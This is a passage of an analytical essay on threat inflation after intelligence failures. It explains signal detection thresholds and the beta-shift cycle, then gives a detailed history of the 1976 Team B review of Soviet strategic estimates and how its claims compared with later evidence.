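# Threat inflation after missed threats: Team B, the one percent doctrine, the Iraq weapons estimate and AI risk assessment

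## What threat inflation is and how a missed threat can cause it

Threat inflation means stating a threat as more likely, larger or nearer than the evidence available at the time supports. The phrase came into popular use after the United States went to war with Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq did not have, but the problem is older. According to one explanation, an intelligence service fails to foresee an attack, takes the blame, changes how it works, and later reports a danger that does not exist. Three American episodes are relevant to this explanation: the 1976 exercise called Team B, in which outside experts challenged the official estimates of the Soviet Union; the "one percent doctrine" of the years after 11 September 2001; and the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Companies that develop AI systems now face a similar difficulty when they judge whether a new model could help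 someone build a weapon.

Scholars disagree about whether the term should imply a motive. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, offer as a baseline "the attempt by elites to create concern for a threat" beyond what a disinterested analysis would justify, though they admit that several contributors to the volume find this imperfect. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* ties the practice more closely to interest, describing groups that benefit from an expansive foreign policy and promote themselves by exaggerating dangers. Both accounts fit a politician trying to build support for a war better than they fit an analyst who sincerely reads too much into a satellite photograph. Because the cause of the exaggeration is in dispute, a wider definition that covers both sincere and insincere exaggeration works better than one that assumes a motive.

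Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs, any one of which is enough to distinguish inflation from the ordinary caution of threat assessors. The first is a claim that goes beyond what disinterested experts would credit as plausible. The second is asserting the worst case on one factual question after another, when the questions are largely unrelated and honest errors should fall in both directions. The third is a double standard of evidence that favours the worst case. The fourth is circular reasoning, in which a government's hostile intentions are taken as proof that it has weapons, and the weapons as proof of the intentions.

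The four signs do not include a claim turning out to be false. An estimate can be wrong and still be a fair reading of the evidence available at the time, and an inflated one can come true by luck. Realist scholars, as Thrall and Cramer summarise their position, argue that leaders can never be sure of another state's intentions, that ambiguous intelligence allows many readings, and that usually nobody can say at the time which readings are implausible. This argument weakens Kaufmann's first sign, which depends on what a panel of disinterested experts would have thought. It weakens the last two much less, because a reader can find a double standard or a circular argument in the reasoning without knowing how things turned out.

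The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, list two habits that make it hard to judge an old estimate by the evidence available at the time. People who know that an event happened exaggerate how clearly they saw it coming, and people judge a decision more by its result than by the care that went into it. People investigating a missed attack are therefore likely to think the warnings were clearer than they were.

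The American cases at least left a written record. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgement on a question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, circulates terms of reference, one or more analysts write a draft, and officials from all the agencies then negotiate the text. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* adds that they negotiate line by line and attach a level of confidence to each key judgement before the agency heads approve the whole estimate. The U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* provision requires the council to include "alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community", and an agency that disagrees can put its view in the text or in a footnote. Earlier in the Cold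 War, the Office of National Estimates ran the process. A Wilson Center publication notes that it usually pushed for consensus but also put irreconcilable dissents in footnotes. Those footnotes show historians what doubts people held at the time. The negotiation can also make judgements less clear. A deputy director of central intelligence who had run the process told the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, that it watered judgements down.

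The same commission popularized the phrase "failure of imagination", which it used for a danger that officials had not pictured. More broadly, it means failing to consider any possibility that the evidence allowed, including a harmless one. An analyst who never asks whether a government that obstructs inspectors might have nothing left to hide has failed in the same way as one who never asks whether hijackers might use an airliner as a missile, although only the second failure is likely to lead to a public inquiry.

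### Thresholds and discrimination

Overcorrection is a change made after one kind of error that produces the opposite kind. Signal detection theory, which grew out of the military problem of spotting aircraft by radar, gives a precise account of how this happens. McClelland (2011) applied the theory to intelligence analysis in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*. An analyst who stays quiet about a real threat has made a miss, and one who raises an alert when there is no threat has made a false positive, which the theory calls a false alarm. Evidence comes in degrees, but an alert is either raised or not, so the analyst needs a threshold, which is the amount of evidence required to declare a threat. Discrimination is how well the assessment tells real threats from absent ones, wherever the threshold lies.

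Suppose an agency examines 1,000 suspected threats, of which 100 are real, and scores each on the strength of the evidence. The scores average 0 for the 900 that are not real and 1 for the real ones. Both sets of scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap a good deal.

The agency starts with a threshold of 1.5. It misses 69 of the 100 real threats and produces 60 false positives among the 900 cases with no threat. Then one of the 69 missed threats leads to a disaster. Investigators find the file, see that it had a score of 1.2, and ask why nobody acted. The agency lowers its threshold to 0. It now misses 16 real threats and produces 450 false positives.

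| Average score of real threats | Threshold | Misses (of 100 real) | False positives (of 900 absent) | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 69 | 60 | 34% |
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 450 | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 143 | 37% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 34 | 49 | 57% |

Between the first row and the second the agency has learned nothing about telling threats apart. The standard measure of discrimination shows this. It is written d′ ("d prime"):

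d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

The hit rate is the share of real threats that draw an alert, and the false positive rate is the share of cases with no threat that draw one. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. In the first row the hit rate is 31% and the false positive rate is 6.7%, which gives −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1. In the second row the rates are 84% and 50%, which gives 1 − 0 = 1.

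Suppose instead that the agency gets better evidence, say from a well-placed source, and that this moves the average score of real threats from 1 to 2. With a threshold of 1, it misses 16 threats, the same number as it did at a threshold of 0 with the old evidence, but raises 143 false positives instead of 450. That is still more than twice the 60 it began with, because the agency has used all of the improvement, and more, to avoid misses. With a threshold of 1.6, it would have 34 misses and 49 false positives, fewer of both than at the start. Better discrimination lets the agency reduce both errors if it sets the threshold sensibly, whereas lowering the threshold alone reduces misses only by adding false positives.

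So it matters whether a reform after a missed threat changes the threshold for reporting threats or the ability to discriminate between real and absent ones. An instruction to report whatever analysts cannot rule out lowers the threshold. A new source, or a test that real and absent threats would fail at different rates, improves discrimination. Many reforms are hard to classify, and the usual language is ambiguous. An order to "connect more dots" could mean lowering the threshold or improving discrimination. Tetlock and Mellers observe that critics blamed the failure of 2001 on not connecting the dots and the failure over Iraq on connecting too many.

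Outsiders also cannot easily measure what a reform did. Tetlock and Mellers draw curves for the agencies' accuracy but call them purely speculative, because no one has kept the scores needed to calculate them. The wording of estimates is part of the reason. McClelland searched recent unclassified NIEs and found that each had a page explaining its scale of probability words, but the estimates seldom used those words and much more often used "could". A forecast that something could happen cannot be scored, because no outcome would prove it wrong.

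A miss can also lead to more false positives without any change of threshold. An agency that has suffered a failure of imagination may start considering more possible threats. Suppose the agency in the example adds 1,000 suspicions that are more remote than the original ones, with only 10 of them real, and keeps its original threshold and evidence. It will catch about three more real threats and raise about 66 more false positives, which doubles the number of false positives and leaves roughly one alert in five real. Considering more possibilities is often right, but the new ones are mostly less likely than the old, so an alert about one of them deserves less belief even when the evidence has the same score.

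### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The likelihood ratio measures that last point. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if the threat is real, divided by its probability if the threat is not real. McClelland gives the example of a company whose drug test is positive for 95% of users and 5% of non-users. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19, which is strong evidence. But if only 2% of the staff use drugs, the odds that an employee is a user are 1 to 49 before the test. A positive result multiplies those odds by 19, to 19 to 49, so the chance that an employee who tests positive uses drugs is about 28%.

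An unlikely threat can remain unlikely even after strong evidence for it appears. Evidence that would turn up just as often without the threat as with it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's estimate of how likely the threat is, however sinister the evidence looks.

In the invented example, with the frightened agency's original evidence, a score of exactly 0 has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. Such a score is less common among real threats than among absent ones, so it lowers the chance that the threat is real from 10% to about 6%. At its new threshold, the agency raises an alert anyway. This may be reasonable, since acting on a 6% chance is the right choice if a miss is at least fifteen times as bad as a false positive. But the agency should not tell its government that the threat is probable. The harm each error would do should affect the decision-maker's threshold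 for acting, but not the assessor's statement of likelihood, which should depend on the evidence alone. If fear of a harmful miss raises the stated likelihood, the assessor is inflating the threat.

### From one error to the other

Tetlock and Mellers think that agencies routinely move back and forth in this way. They call this the "beta-shift cycle", after beta, the theory's name for the threshold. When critics attack an agency for a miss, it lowers its threshold. The resulting false positives give it a reputation for crying wolf, so it raises the threshold again, and the next miss restarts the cycle. Each shift responds to the last complaint without improving accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers add that agencies under this pressure have reason to obscure their records, since a clear record gives critics more to attack.

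The evidence that this happens is strong for individuals in experiments. McClelland cites numerous studies in which people moved their thresholds when the experimenters changed the relative severity of the two errors. For organisations, he offers examples and says he is speculating. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the American frigate *Stark*, whose crew had tracked the aircraft without judging it hostile, and killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes*, also in the Persian Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the first event probably made commanders in the Gulf more ready to fire. He suggests that the attacks of 2001 similarly contributed to the mistake about Iraq's weapons. Both pairs of events happened in the order we would expect from overcorrection, but there is little other evidence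 that the first event led to the second, and the *Vincennes* crew may have made the same mistake even if the *Stark* had never been hit.

McClelland writes that terrorism analysts learned from the failed bombing of an airliner at Christmas 2009 that missing something is worse for them than any number of false positives, while analysts who warn about weapons programmes had learned the reverse from Iraq. If he is right, an intelligence community has several thresholds, and they can move in opposite directions in the same years.

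In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partner countries. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. This finding is more awkward for the theory that missed threats cause threat inflation. If officials are prone to false positives in general, a false positive that follows a miss may not have been caused by the miss.

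A missed threat is only one of the proposed causes of threat inflation. Thrall and Cramer sort the explanations into four schools. Realists expect the largest overestimates after a surprise attack, when uncertainty is high and leaders focus on the worst case, but they consider this a rational response to danger rather than an error. Psychologists point to existing beliefs, because people interpret ambiguous facts in light of their expectations and tend to attribute a rival's arms purchases to its hostile character. A third school points to domestic politics and to the officials, agencies and lobbies that gain from alarm. Kaufmann belongs to this school and argues that the Bush administration selected intelligence on Iraq to support a policy it had already chosen. Constructivists attribute the perception of threats to national identity and to the way a society talks about its enemies.

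Kaufmann's signs will not always separate these causes, because an honest agency that has lowered its threshold across the board will also assert the worst case on one unrelated question after another. Dates and documents are better evidence. If a miss caused the inflation, the people who made the later judgement, or their predecessors in the same office, should have judged differently before the miss, and someone should be able to name the change in method that came between the miss and the later judgement. A conviction that an official already held ten years before the miss cannot have come from it, though the miss may have made others more willing to listen. Political pressure should appear as a gap between what the estimators wrote and what ministers or presidents said in public, or as a draft that changed after a visit. The remaining possible cause is the adversary's own conduct. A government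 that bluffs, or that hides the destruction of its weapons along with the weapons, can mislead a careful assessor who has not overcorrected for anything. In that case, it should be hard to find dissenters who had the same files and got the answer right.

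## Team B in 1976: why it was created, who sat on it and what it argued

Around 1960 the US intelligence agencies greatly overestimated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union was deploying, and for much of the following decade they underestimated the number. An ICBM can carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other in about half an hour. The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of early 1960 projected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961, and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. After satellites photographed the launch sites, the agencies cut their figure in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was probably under ten.

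In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 launchers in 1970. It had about 1,300 that year, and the United States had 1,054. The forecast depended on a view of Soviet aims as well as on photographs of construction sites. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), by Team B, a group of outside critics of these estimates, quotes a judgement from the mid-1960s that the Soviet Union did not aim to match the United States in such weapons. By 1967–68 the estimators accepted that it might want parity, but they did not treat Soviet superiority as a serious possibility until 1974–75.

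CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft review by intelligence staff of the estimates since 1960, traces the second error to the reasoning of the late-1960s estimators. They had considered how long the current building programmes had run, how obsolete the missiles were and what other programmes would cost, and had concluded that construction would soon stop. They had little analysis of what the Soviet arms industry could sustain. Someone at a meeting of the outside critics in September 1976 saw the error as an overcorrection for the first. The minutes, CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), record the belief of this participant, whose name is redacted, that underestimates follow overestimates in a cycle, with political pressure as another factor. The error makes sense without the embarrassment of 1961, though that embarrassment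 may have made the estimators readier to believe that construction would stop.

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, made the second error a public issue in 1974. In "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", an article in the journal *Foreign Policy*, he compared the forecasts that defence secretaries gave Congress in the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Even the high end of the forecast range usually fell short. He called the underestimation systematic and used it to argue against the common belief that American exaggeration of the Soviet threat was driving an arms race. Critics replied that his period began conveniently after the missile gap, and that launcher counts left out other forecasts, such as those of Soviet missile defences, that had been too high. These replies narrow his charge but don't refute it, because the launcher forecasts were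 low year after year. The errors were hardly independent, though, since each year's forecast began from much the same assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted.

### The Board's letter and Bush's consent

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who reviewed the agencies' work for the White House, agreed with Wohlstetter about the estimates. Its members in 1975 included the physicist Edward Teller, the inventor Edwin Land and George Shultz, later secretary of state. *Talker for Lunch with PFIAB Thursday, August 7, 1975* (Ober, 1975) notes that Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, had suggested in June that the Board put its views to President Ford. But on the morning of 8 August, hours before the Board met Ford, Kissinger told the president that its members were "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit",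 according to a source note in the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

At that meeting, the Board's chairman, retired admiral George W. Anderson Jr., handed Ford a letter. In *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*, Anderson (1975) called the 1974 estimate of Soviet intercontinental forces seriously misleading and complacent. The estimators had judged it extremely unlikely that Soviet leaders would, within ten years, think they could attack the United States and escape devastating retaliation. Anderson objected that they stated this as fact when the evidence was conflicting, often flimsy and in places missing.

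He gave three examples. The estimators had averaged the best and worst cases for the accuracy of Soviet missiles, although the data could support either. Compared with their figure, the greater accuracy he thought possible was equivalent to an almost tenfold increase in explosive effect on the target. He also thought that gaps in the evidence ruled out confident forecasts, for the next ten years, of the safety of American missile submarines and the ability of low-flying American bombers to get through Soviet air defences.

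The complaint about averaging is sound, because averaging two incompatible readings produces a number that nobody believes and hides the disagreement from the reader. The argument about submarines is weaker. Anderson wrote that it might take a very long time to learn the nature of new Soviet threats to the submarines, so it was imprudent to minimise the chance of a breakthrough. Missing evidence is a reason to widen the range of a forecast, but it does not show that a breakthrough is coming.

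Anderson's first recommendation was competitive analysis, in which a second group judges the same evidence independently and the results are compared. He also suggested that policymakers ask the agencies for their best case that the country faced a serious problem and their best case that it did not. The 1976 experiment adopted the first idea without the second, which caused much of the later trouble.

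William Colby, who as Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA and was responsible for the joint estimates, resisted. With the agency chiefs' unanimous agreement, he proposed that the Board first examine the estimate then in preparation, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). In December he told Anderson that the Board's statements were "so sweeping" that they needed a specific reply from his experts. His letter is preserved with the CIA's *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975). According to the briefing notes, the briefers told the Board that their judgements had not changed markedly since 1974 but that their description of Soviet programmes was now more pessimistic. The agencies had therefore begun to move in the Board's direction before any outside panel met.

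The Board found weaknesses in the 1975 estimate too, and in April 1976 it asked again for an experiment. By then George Bush, the future president, had replaced Colby. In May a CIA official passed the Board's paper to colleagues and urged them not to be "unduly defensive" (CIA, *PFIAB Study*, 1976). Later that month Bush approved a draft of the experiment's rules with the words "let her fly!!"

The agencies were in a poor position to refuse, because in the same month the CIA published a large upward revision of its estimate of Soviet defence spending. The *New York Times* reported that the CIA had doubled its figure. According to the State Department notes, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, explained to Ford that the agencies had underestimated what the Soviet Union spent and overestimated its efficiency, and that this made no difference to its military strength. The same weapons had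 cost more than the CIA thought. But the headline would have looked like further proof to anyone who already suspected the agencies of underestimating the Soviet Union.

### How the experiment ran

By June the Board and Bush had settled the procedure. Cherne, who had by then succeeded Anderson as chairman, proposed twelve ground rules in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (Cherne)*. The agencies' own analysts, whom he called the "A Team", would write the annual estimate of Soviet intercontinental forces as usual. On three questions, a "B Team" of experts with no part in that estimate would see the same information and write to the same timetable. Each side would then read the other's draft, meet to defend its use of the evidence, revise its own draft if it wished and comment in writing on the other's. Cherne wrote twice that the discussions should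 not aim for compromise or consensus. The heads of the agencies would study the whole package, and selected readers would receive the B Teams' papers with the final estimate. A panel of senior civilian and military readers would review the experiment afterwards.

These are good rules for finding weak reasoning, and none of them required the B Teams to be more alarmed than the agencies. Cherne asked for alternative descriptions, explanations and judgements of what the Soviet Union was doing, and these could have been milder than the agencies' own.

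There were three B Teams. Two examined technical questions, the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs and Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third examined Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" nearly always refers to the third. Minutes of a September meeting between members of all three show that the technical panels had difficulties with their data. Roland Herbst, who spoke for the accuracy panel, said that it had no data on the quality of the guidance systems in two of the newest Soviet missiles, although its members believed that Soviet instruments were better than the NIE allowed. The air defence panel had more data than its members could evaluate in the time available.

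After the first drafts, the two sides confronted each other formally three times. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found "mutual give-and-take" in the technical sessions and judged the outsiders' contribution clearly constructive. There was little give-and-take on Soviet objectives, except on some technical points. The agencies made this worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents.

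Team B's report on objectives is dated 1 December 1976. The agencies' estimate followed on 21 December, according to *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism*. Five days later the *New York Times* reported that the challenge had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees". The Senate committee found this false. It also found that details had leaked on several occasions, against explicit instructions from Bush and Cherne, but it could not determine who was responsible.

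The CIA minutes of 2 December show that the objectives panel wanted readers outside the government. Its leader, Richard Pipes, read out a memorandum refusing to declassify the report, then suggested writing articles that left out classified information, and even filing a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Paul Wolfowitz, one of the advisers, feared that selective leaks would distort and discredit the report. The minutes are not evidence that anyone on the panel spoke to the newspapers.

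### Who sat on the objectives panel

Pipes was a Harvard historian of Russia. His four associates were William Van Cleave, a professor; Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the air force; and two retired generals, John Vogt of the air force and Daniel Graham of the army. Graham had recently headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. Five advisers joined them: the ambassadors Foy Kohler and Seymour Weiss; Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence; Jasper Welch, a serving air force general; and Wolfowitz, then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Wolfowitz was later deputy secretary of defence during the invasion of Iraq.

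Team B stated in the introduction to its report that its members "were deliberately selected" from experts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Its mandate was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious and more threatening than the NIEs allowed and, if so, to explain where the estimators had gone wrong. Nobody asked the panel to consider whether Soviet objectives were less threatening. The National Institute for Public Policy reprinted excerpts from the report in 2025 with an approving preface, but left out the sentence about selection.

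The panel settled its main objection to the NIE before it began work on the evidence. According to the minutes of its first meeting, on 18 August, the participants agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief" and that the NIE was based on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The library of documents that Pipes had promised them was not complete until the following Monday, though some members already knew the estimates from government service. A week later Pipes described the task more openly, as seeing whether the data allowed a different estimate of the threat and, if so, making as strong a case for it as possible.

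Members had twelve weeks, and several could offer only a day or two a week, so the panel had little chance to change its mind. It admitted in the report's introduction that the time was insufficient and that the report had suffered as a result.

The panel's members had never shared the agencies' judgement, which suggests that their views were not an overcorrection for the low forecasts of the 1960s. Those forecasts gave them a grievance and an official hearing, but cannot explain the pessimistic views for which the organisers chose them.

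### The argument about Soviet objectives

Team B argued that the estimators' evidence, which came from satellites and listening devices, showed what weapons the Soviet Union had but not what its leaders meant to do with them. Analysts need some idea of the weapons' purpose to interpret them, it said, and those who do not state that idea openly will adopt one without noticing, usually by assuming that the adversary thinks as they do. The panel called this "mirror-imaging" and thought Americans were especially prone to it, because a commercial, democratic and geographically secure society regards war as an aberration and assumes that everyone else does too.

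The panel then listed what it took to be the estimators' unspoken assumptions and answered each of them.

| Assumption that Team B found in the NIEs | Team B's answer |
|---|---|
| Past invasions have made Soviet leaders insecure, so their policy is defensive | Russia has done more invading than it has suffered, and it seeks security at its neighbours' expense |
| They want enough weapons to deter an attack, as Americans do | They want to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and see deterrence as part of that |
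| They would like to move money from the military to consumers | They have little interest in raising living standards much, and fear that comfort would weaken patriotism |
| They mostly react to American programmes | They follow long-term plans of their own |
| They are cautious by nature | They are cautious because they have been weaker, and will be bolder as they gain strength |
| Talk of worldwide socialist victory is rhetoric for domestic use | In an authoritarian state the leaders' pronouncements are instructions |

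The second row was the centre of the dispute. American planners thought in terms of mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither gains by attacking. If Soviet leaders thought the same way, they would have no reason to build far beyond parity. The panel argued that they had never accepted the doctrine. It said they followed Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who treated war as an instrument of politics, and judged their position by the "correlation of forces", a Soviet term that covered economic strength, social cohesion and morale as well as weapons. The panel argued that nuclear superiority would be useful to them even if they never fired a missile, because it would neutralise the American deterrent and let them exploit their larger conventional armies.

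The panel concluded that Soviet leaders were determined to gain as much strategic superiority as they could, and might believe they could achieve the ability to win a war. It warned of a possible threat "cresting" between 1980 and 1983. It also argued that the Soviet Union used arms control talks and détente, the relaxation of tension that the United States was then pursuing, as ways to compete.

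The estimators should have defended their assumptions and often did not. But the lack of support for their assumption that Soviet leaders wanted parity was not evidence that those leaders wanted superiority. Team B needed its own evidence for that, and two of its main arguments are weaker than they look.

The panel granted that Soviet leaders had been prudent and had usually backed down when faced with a possible military confrontation with the United States, and it attributed this to their weakness at the time. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats caution as proof of modest aims. But if ambitious leaders in a weak position behave just as cautiously as contented ones, Soviet caution has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and favors neither the panel's reading nor the estimators'.

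Team B also held that Communist rulers had to tell their own officials roughly what they meant, since the officials would act on it. When Soviet spokesmen told Westerners that nuclear war would destroy both sides, the panel assumed that they were trying to influence foreign opinion. Trusting internal documents over public diplomacy makes some sense, but as a general rule it comes close to the double standard that Kaufmann lists among the signs of threat inflation, because it takes alarming statements at face value but not reassuring ones. Military writing about victory is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since officers in most armies write about how to win.

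The panel's members disagreed in private about why the Soviet Union was building up its forces. At the third meeting, Graham said that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a "fringe benefit". Vogt thought that Soviet leaders would rather avoid war, and had built such large forces to make the United States reluctant to use nuclear weapons in defence of territory. These two intentions call for different American responses, but the summary of the final report does not mention the disagreement.

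The participants in the same meeting also discussed missiles fired on a low, fast path that would shorten the warning time. Graham thought that the agencies could expect to detect tests of such a system, and cautioned against pushing intelligence to prove a negative. When Vogt asked why the Soviet Union would not want the capability, Wolfowitz suggested that concealing important capabilities was part of Soviet philosophy. Welch answered that the Soviets had little to gain by concealment in this case. Welch had the stronger argument, because if an assessor may explain any missing evidence by concealment, finding nothing can never lower his estimate of the threat.

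### Which criticisms of method held up

The intelligence staff's draft review of February 1977 is the most useful contemporary check on Team B's report, because the reviewers belonged to the community under attack and still accepted much of the criticism. The CIA reviewers found the charge of mirror-imaging "sustained". Estimators had assumed that Soviet planners believed in assured destruction and would be satisfied with rough parity. A later rereading of documents available at the time showed that the planners had toyed with the idea under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s. The reviewers added that analysts who had noticed how far the Soviet rocket forces developed as an extension of the artillery would have been more likely to expect the Soviets to want superiority.

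The estimators therefore failed partly because they lacked imagination and partly because they neglected "soft" data, such as Soviet military writings and agents' reports. The reviewers found that work on this material had shrunk in the later 1960s and was recovering only slowly in the 1970s, because skilled people had left and readers in government kept asking for hard facts.

They accepted two more criticisms in part. Analysts did tend to assess each Soviet weapon separately and miss the cumulative effect, though mostly because different customers wanted separate reports. Some of the estimates' judgements about how American and Soviet forces would fare against each other also lacked supporting analysis, though about half of those in a sample of recent estimates had reasonable support.

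The reviewers rejected the suggestion that estimators had played down the build-up to suit the policy of détente. They found ordinary analytical reasons for the low forecasts and pointed out that estimates had grown gradually more pessimistic in the 1970s with no clear change of method. They also did not accept all the examples of mirror-imaging. On anti-submarine warfare and energy weapons, analysts had discussed the differences between the two countries before disagreeing with Team B. The reviewers had hoped the panel would offer a well-documented alternative view of Soviet objectives, but they thought its view was "asserted, not documented".

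Team B's recommendations on method were better than its handling of the evidence. It wanted estimators to set out the reasonable interpretations of the evidence, with arguments for and against each, assess how likely each was, and say what further data would settle the matter. It also wanted every major estimate to include a review of the previous two to ten years of forecasts, written by people who had not made them. These reforms could help estimators distinguish real threats from false ones, because they would expose errors in either direction, whereas staffing a panel with known pessimists lowers the amount of evidence it needs to conclude that a threat exists.

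### The Senate's findings

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in February 1978, after interviewing people from every side and studying the estimates back to 1959. It examined only the procedure and did not judge who was right about the Soviet Union. The committee concluded that outside review of the estimates was legitimate and desirable, as the technical panels had shown. But it found that the members of the objectives panel reflected one segment of opinion, so "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". The panel had also spent much of its effort on old estimates, although the agreement called for alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

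The committee did not see the agencies as "doves", because their analysts held a wide range of opinions. It thought their estimate treated Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful. It also thought that both the estimate and Team B's report dwelt on military hardware and defined strategic power narrowly, a fault Team B had criticized in others. The committee observed that intelligence work often focused most on the least likely Soviet action, a nuclear attack. It recommended more competition between analysts, but with panels free of narrow preconceptions of any kind.

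Three senators added separate views, including Gary Hart, a Democrat, who called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He argued that the Board's correspondence showed members found the estimates deficient because they disliked the conclusions. He added that the estimates already included dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than either the CIA or the State Department. Hart accepted that worst-case analysis, an account of the most harmful possibility consistent with the evidence, was valuable, but thought an NIE should rest on the director's best judgement of what was likely to happen. Anderson's letter partly supports Hart, since all three of its examples pointed towards a greater threat. But it also contains complaints about method that hold whatever one thinks of the Soviet Union, and its request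 for a best case on each side would be odd in a disguised political campaign.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, thought the choice of members reasonable. The experiment was meant to discover why earlier estimates had misled, so its organisers turned to people who had disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962, he suggested, would have recruited analysts who had doubted the missile gap. The comparison is a good one, but that panel would have been right because of its evidence, not because its members were sceptics. A panel of known sceptics or known pessimists will reach the conclusion its members already favoured, whether or not the threat is real, so an official learns almost nothing about the adversary from the conclusion alone. He has to read the arguments, and the leaks gave the public mainly the conclusion.

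Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, attacked the committee for refusing to say who was right. He wrote that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so reviewing procedure alone could not determine it. For ten years the estimators had said first that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American missile force, then that it would not substantially exceed it, and then that it would not try for decisive superiority, while dissenters were limited to "little footnotes". He wanted separate teams to each make the best case they could from the evidence. Wallop was right that reviewing procedure cannot show which side had judged the Soviet Union correctly. But the committee's complaint was that the panel could hardly have reached any other conclusion, which could be true even if the conclusion was correct.

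Moynihan proposed judging each line of argument by how well it had predicted and explained recent events. He thought the estimates of the past dozen years had largely failed by that standard, and that Team B's account might do better.

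## How Team B's claims compared with what the Soviet Union did

Moynihan's proposal to judge each argument by how well it predicted events was hard to carry out in 1978, when most of the weapons in dispute were new or unfinished, but it is easier now. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong, and that Team B's specific corrections always made the danger look greater. Garthoff had argued against such readings of Soviet intentions since the 1970s, so his verdict needs checking against Soviet records. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who from 1974 to 1990 advised the Communist Party secretary in charge of the defence industry.

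The second part of Team B's report consists of ten papers on Soviet weapons and related programmes. The table compares Team B's claims on eight of these subjects with the agencies' estimates and later evidence. Most of the last column comes from Garthoff, but the accuracy figures are Podvig's.

| Subject | The agencies' estimate | Team B's claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Mainly for targets in Europe and Asia | Able to attack the United States; perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 built, trained and based for Europe and Asia |
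| Accuracy of new missiles | Half of warheads land within about 470 metres | The agencies underestimated Soviet progress | 650–700 metres |
| Finding American missile submarines | Little potential for success within ten years | New detectors might already be in service | No such capability appeared |
| Civil defence | Could not prevent massive casualties | Likely to keep casualties acceptable; Soviet goal under 10 million | CIA calculated 40 million casualties even with full shelter and evacuation |
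| Missile defence and directed energy | Continuing research, limited prospects | A huge effort; mobile defences could become significant | Neither beam weapons nor mobile defences entered service |
| Mobile missiles | A small SS-16 force | Shorter-range SS-20s could quickly become intercontinental missiles | No SS-16 deployed, no SS-20 converted |
| Economic limits | Cost restrains Soviet forces | The civilian economy imposes no restraint | Spending growth fell to about 2% a year |
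| Shorter-range nuclear forces | In 1964, medium bombers expected to fall to 290–510 by 1970 | The expected decline never came | About 650 in mid-1976 |

The last row is a success for Team B. Garthoff himself records that estimators in the early 1960s expected the number of medium bombers to fall much more sharply than it did.

### The bomber and the mobile missiles

Most of the agencies estimated the Backfire bomber's unrefuelled radius at about 2,800 nautical miles, but a new CIA analysis put it at 1,850 to 2,100. Team B replied that the difference hardly mattered, because every Backfire observed so far had equipment for refuelling in the air. The United States planned to refuel its own FB-111 bombers on the way to Soviet targets, and their unrefuelled radius was shorter than the lowest estimate for the Backfire.

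That is a good argument about what the aircraft could do. The panel listed most of the evidence against its view of what the aircraft was for: the Soviet Union had no sizeable tanker fleet, crews had practised little refuelling, their missions were short, and the bases were in the wrong places. It answered that the Soviet Union was also building the Fencer, a smaller aircraft well suited to attacking Western Europe, and would hardly need both for the same job. It added that the Backfire's real role might not become clear until more were in service. The panel's forecast of 500 aircraft was easier to test, and it was more than twice the true number.

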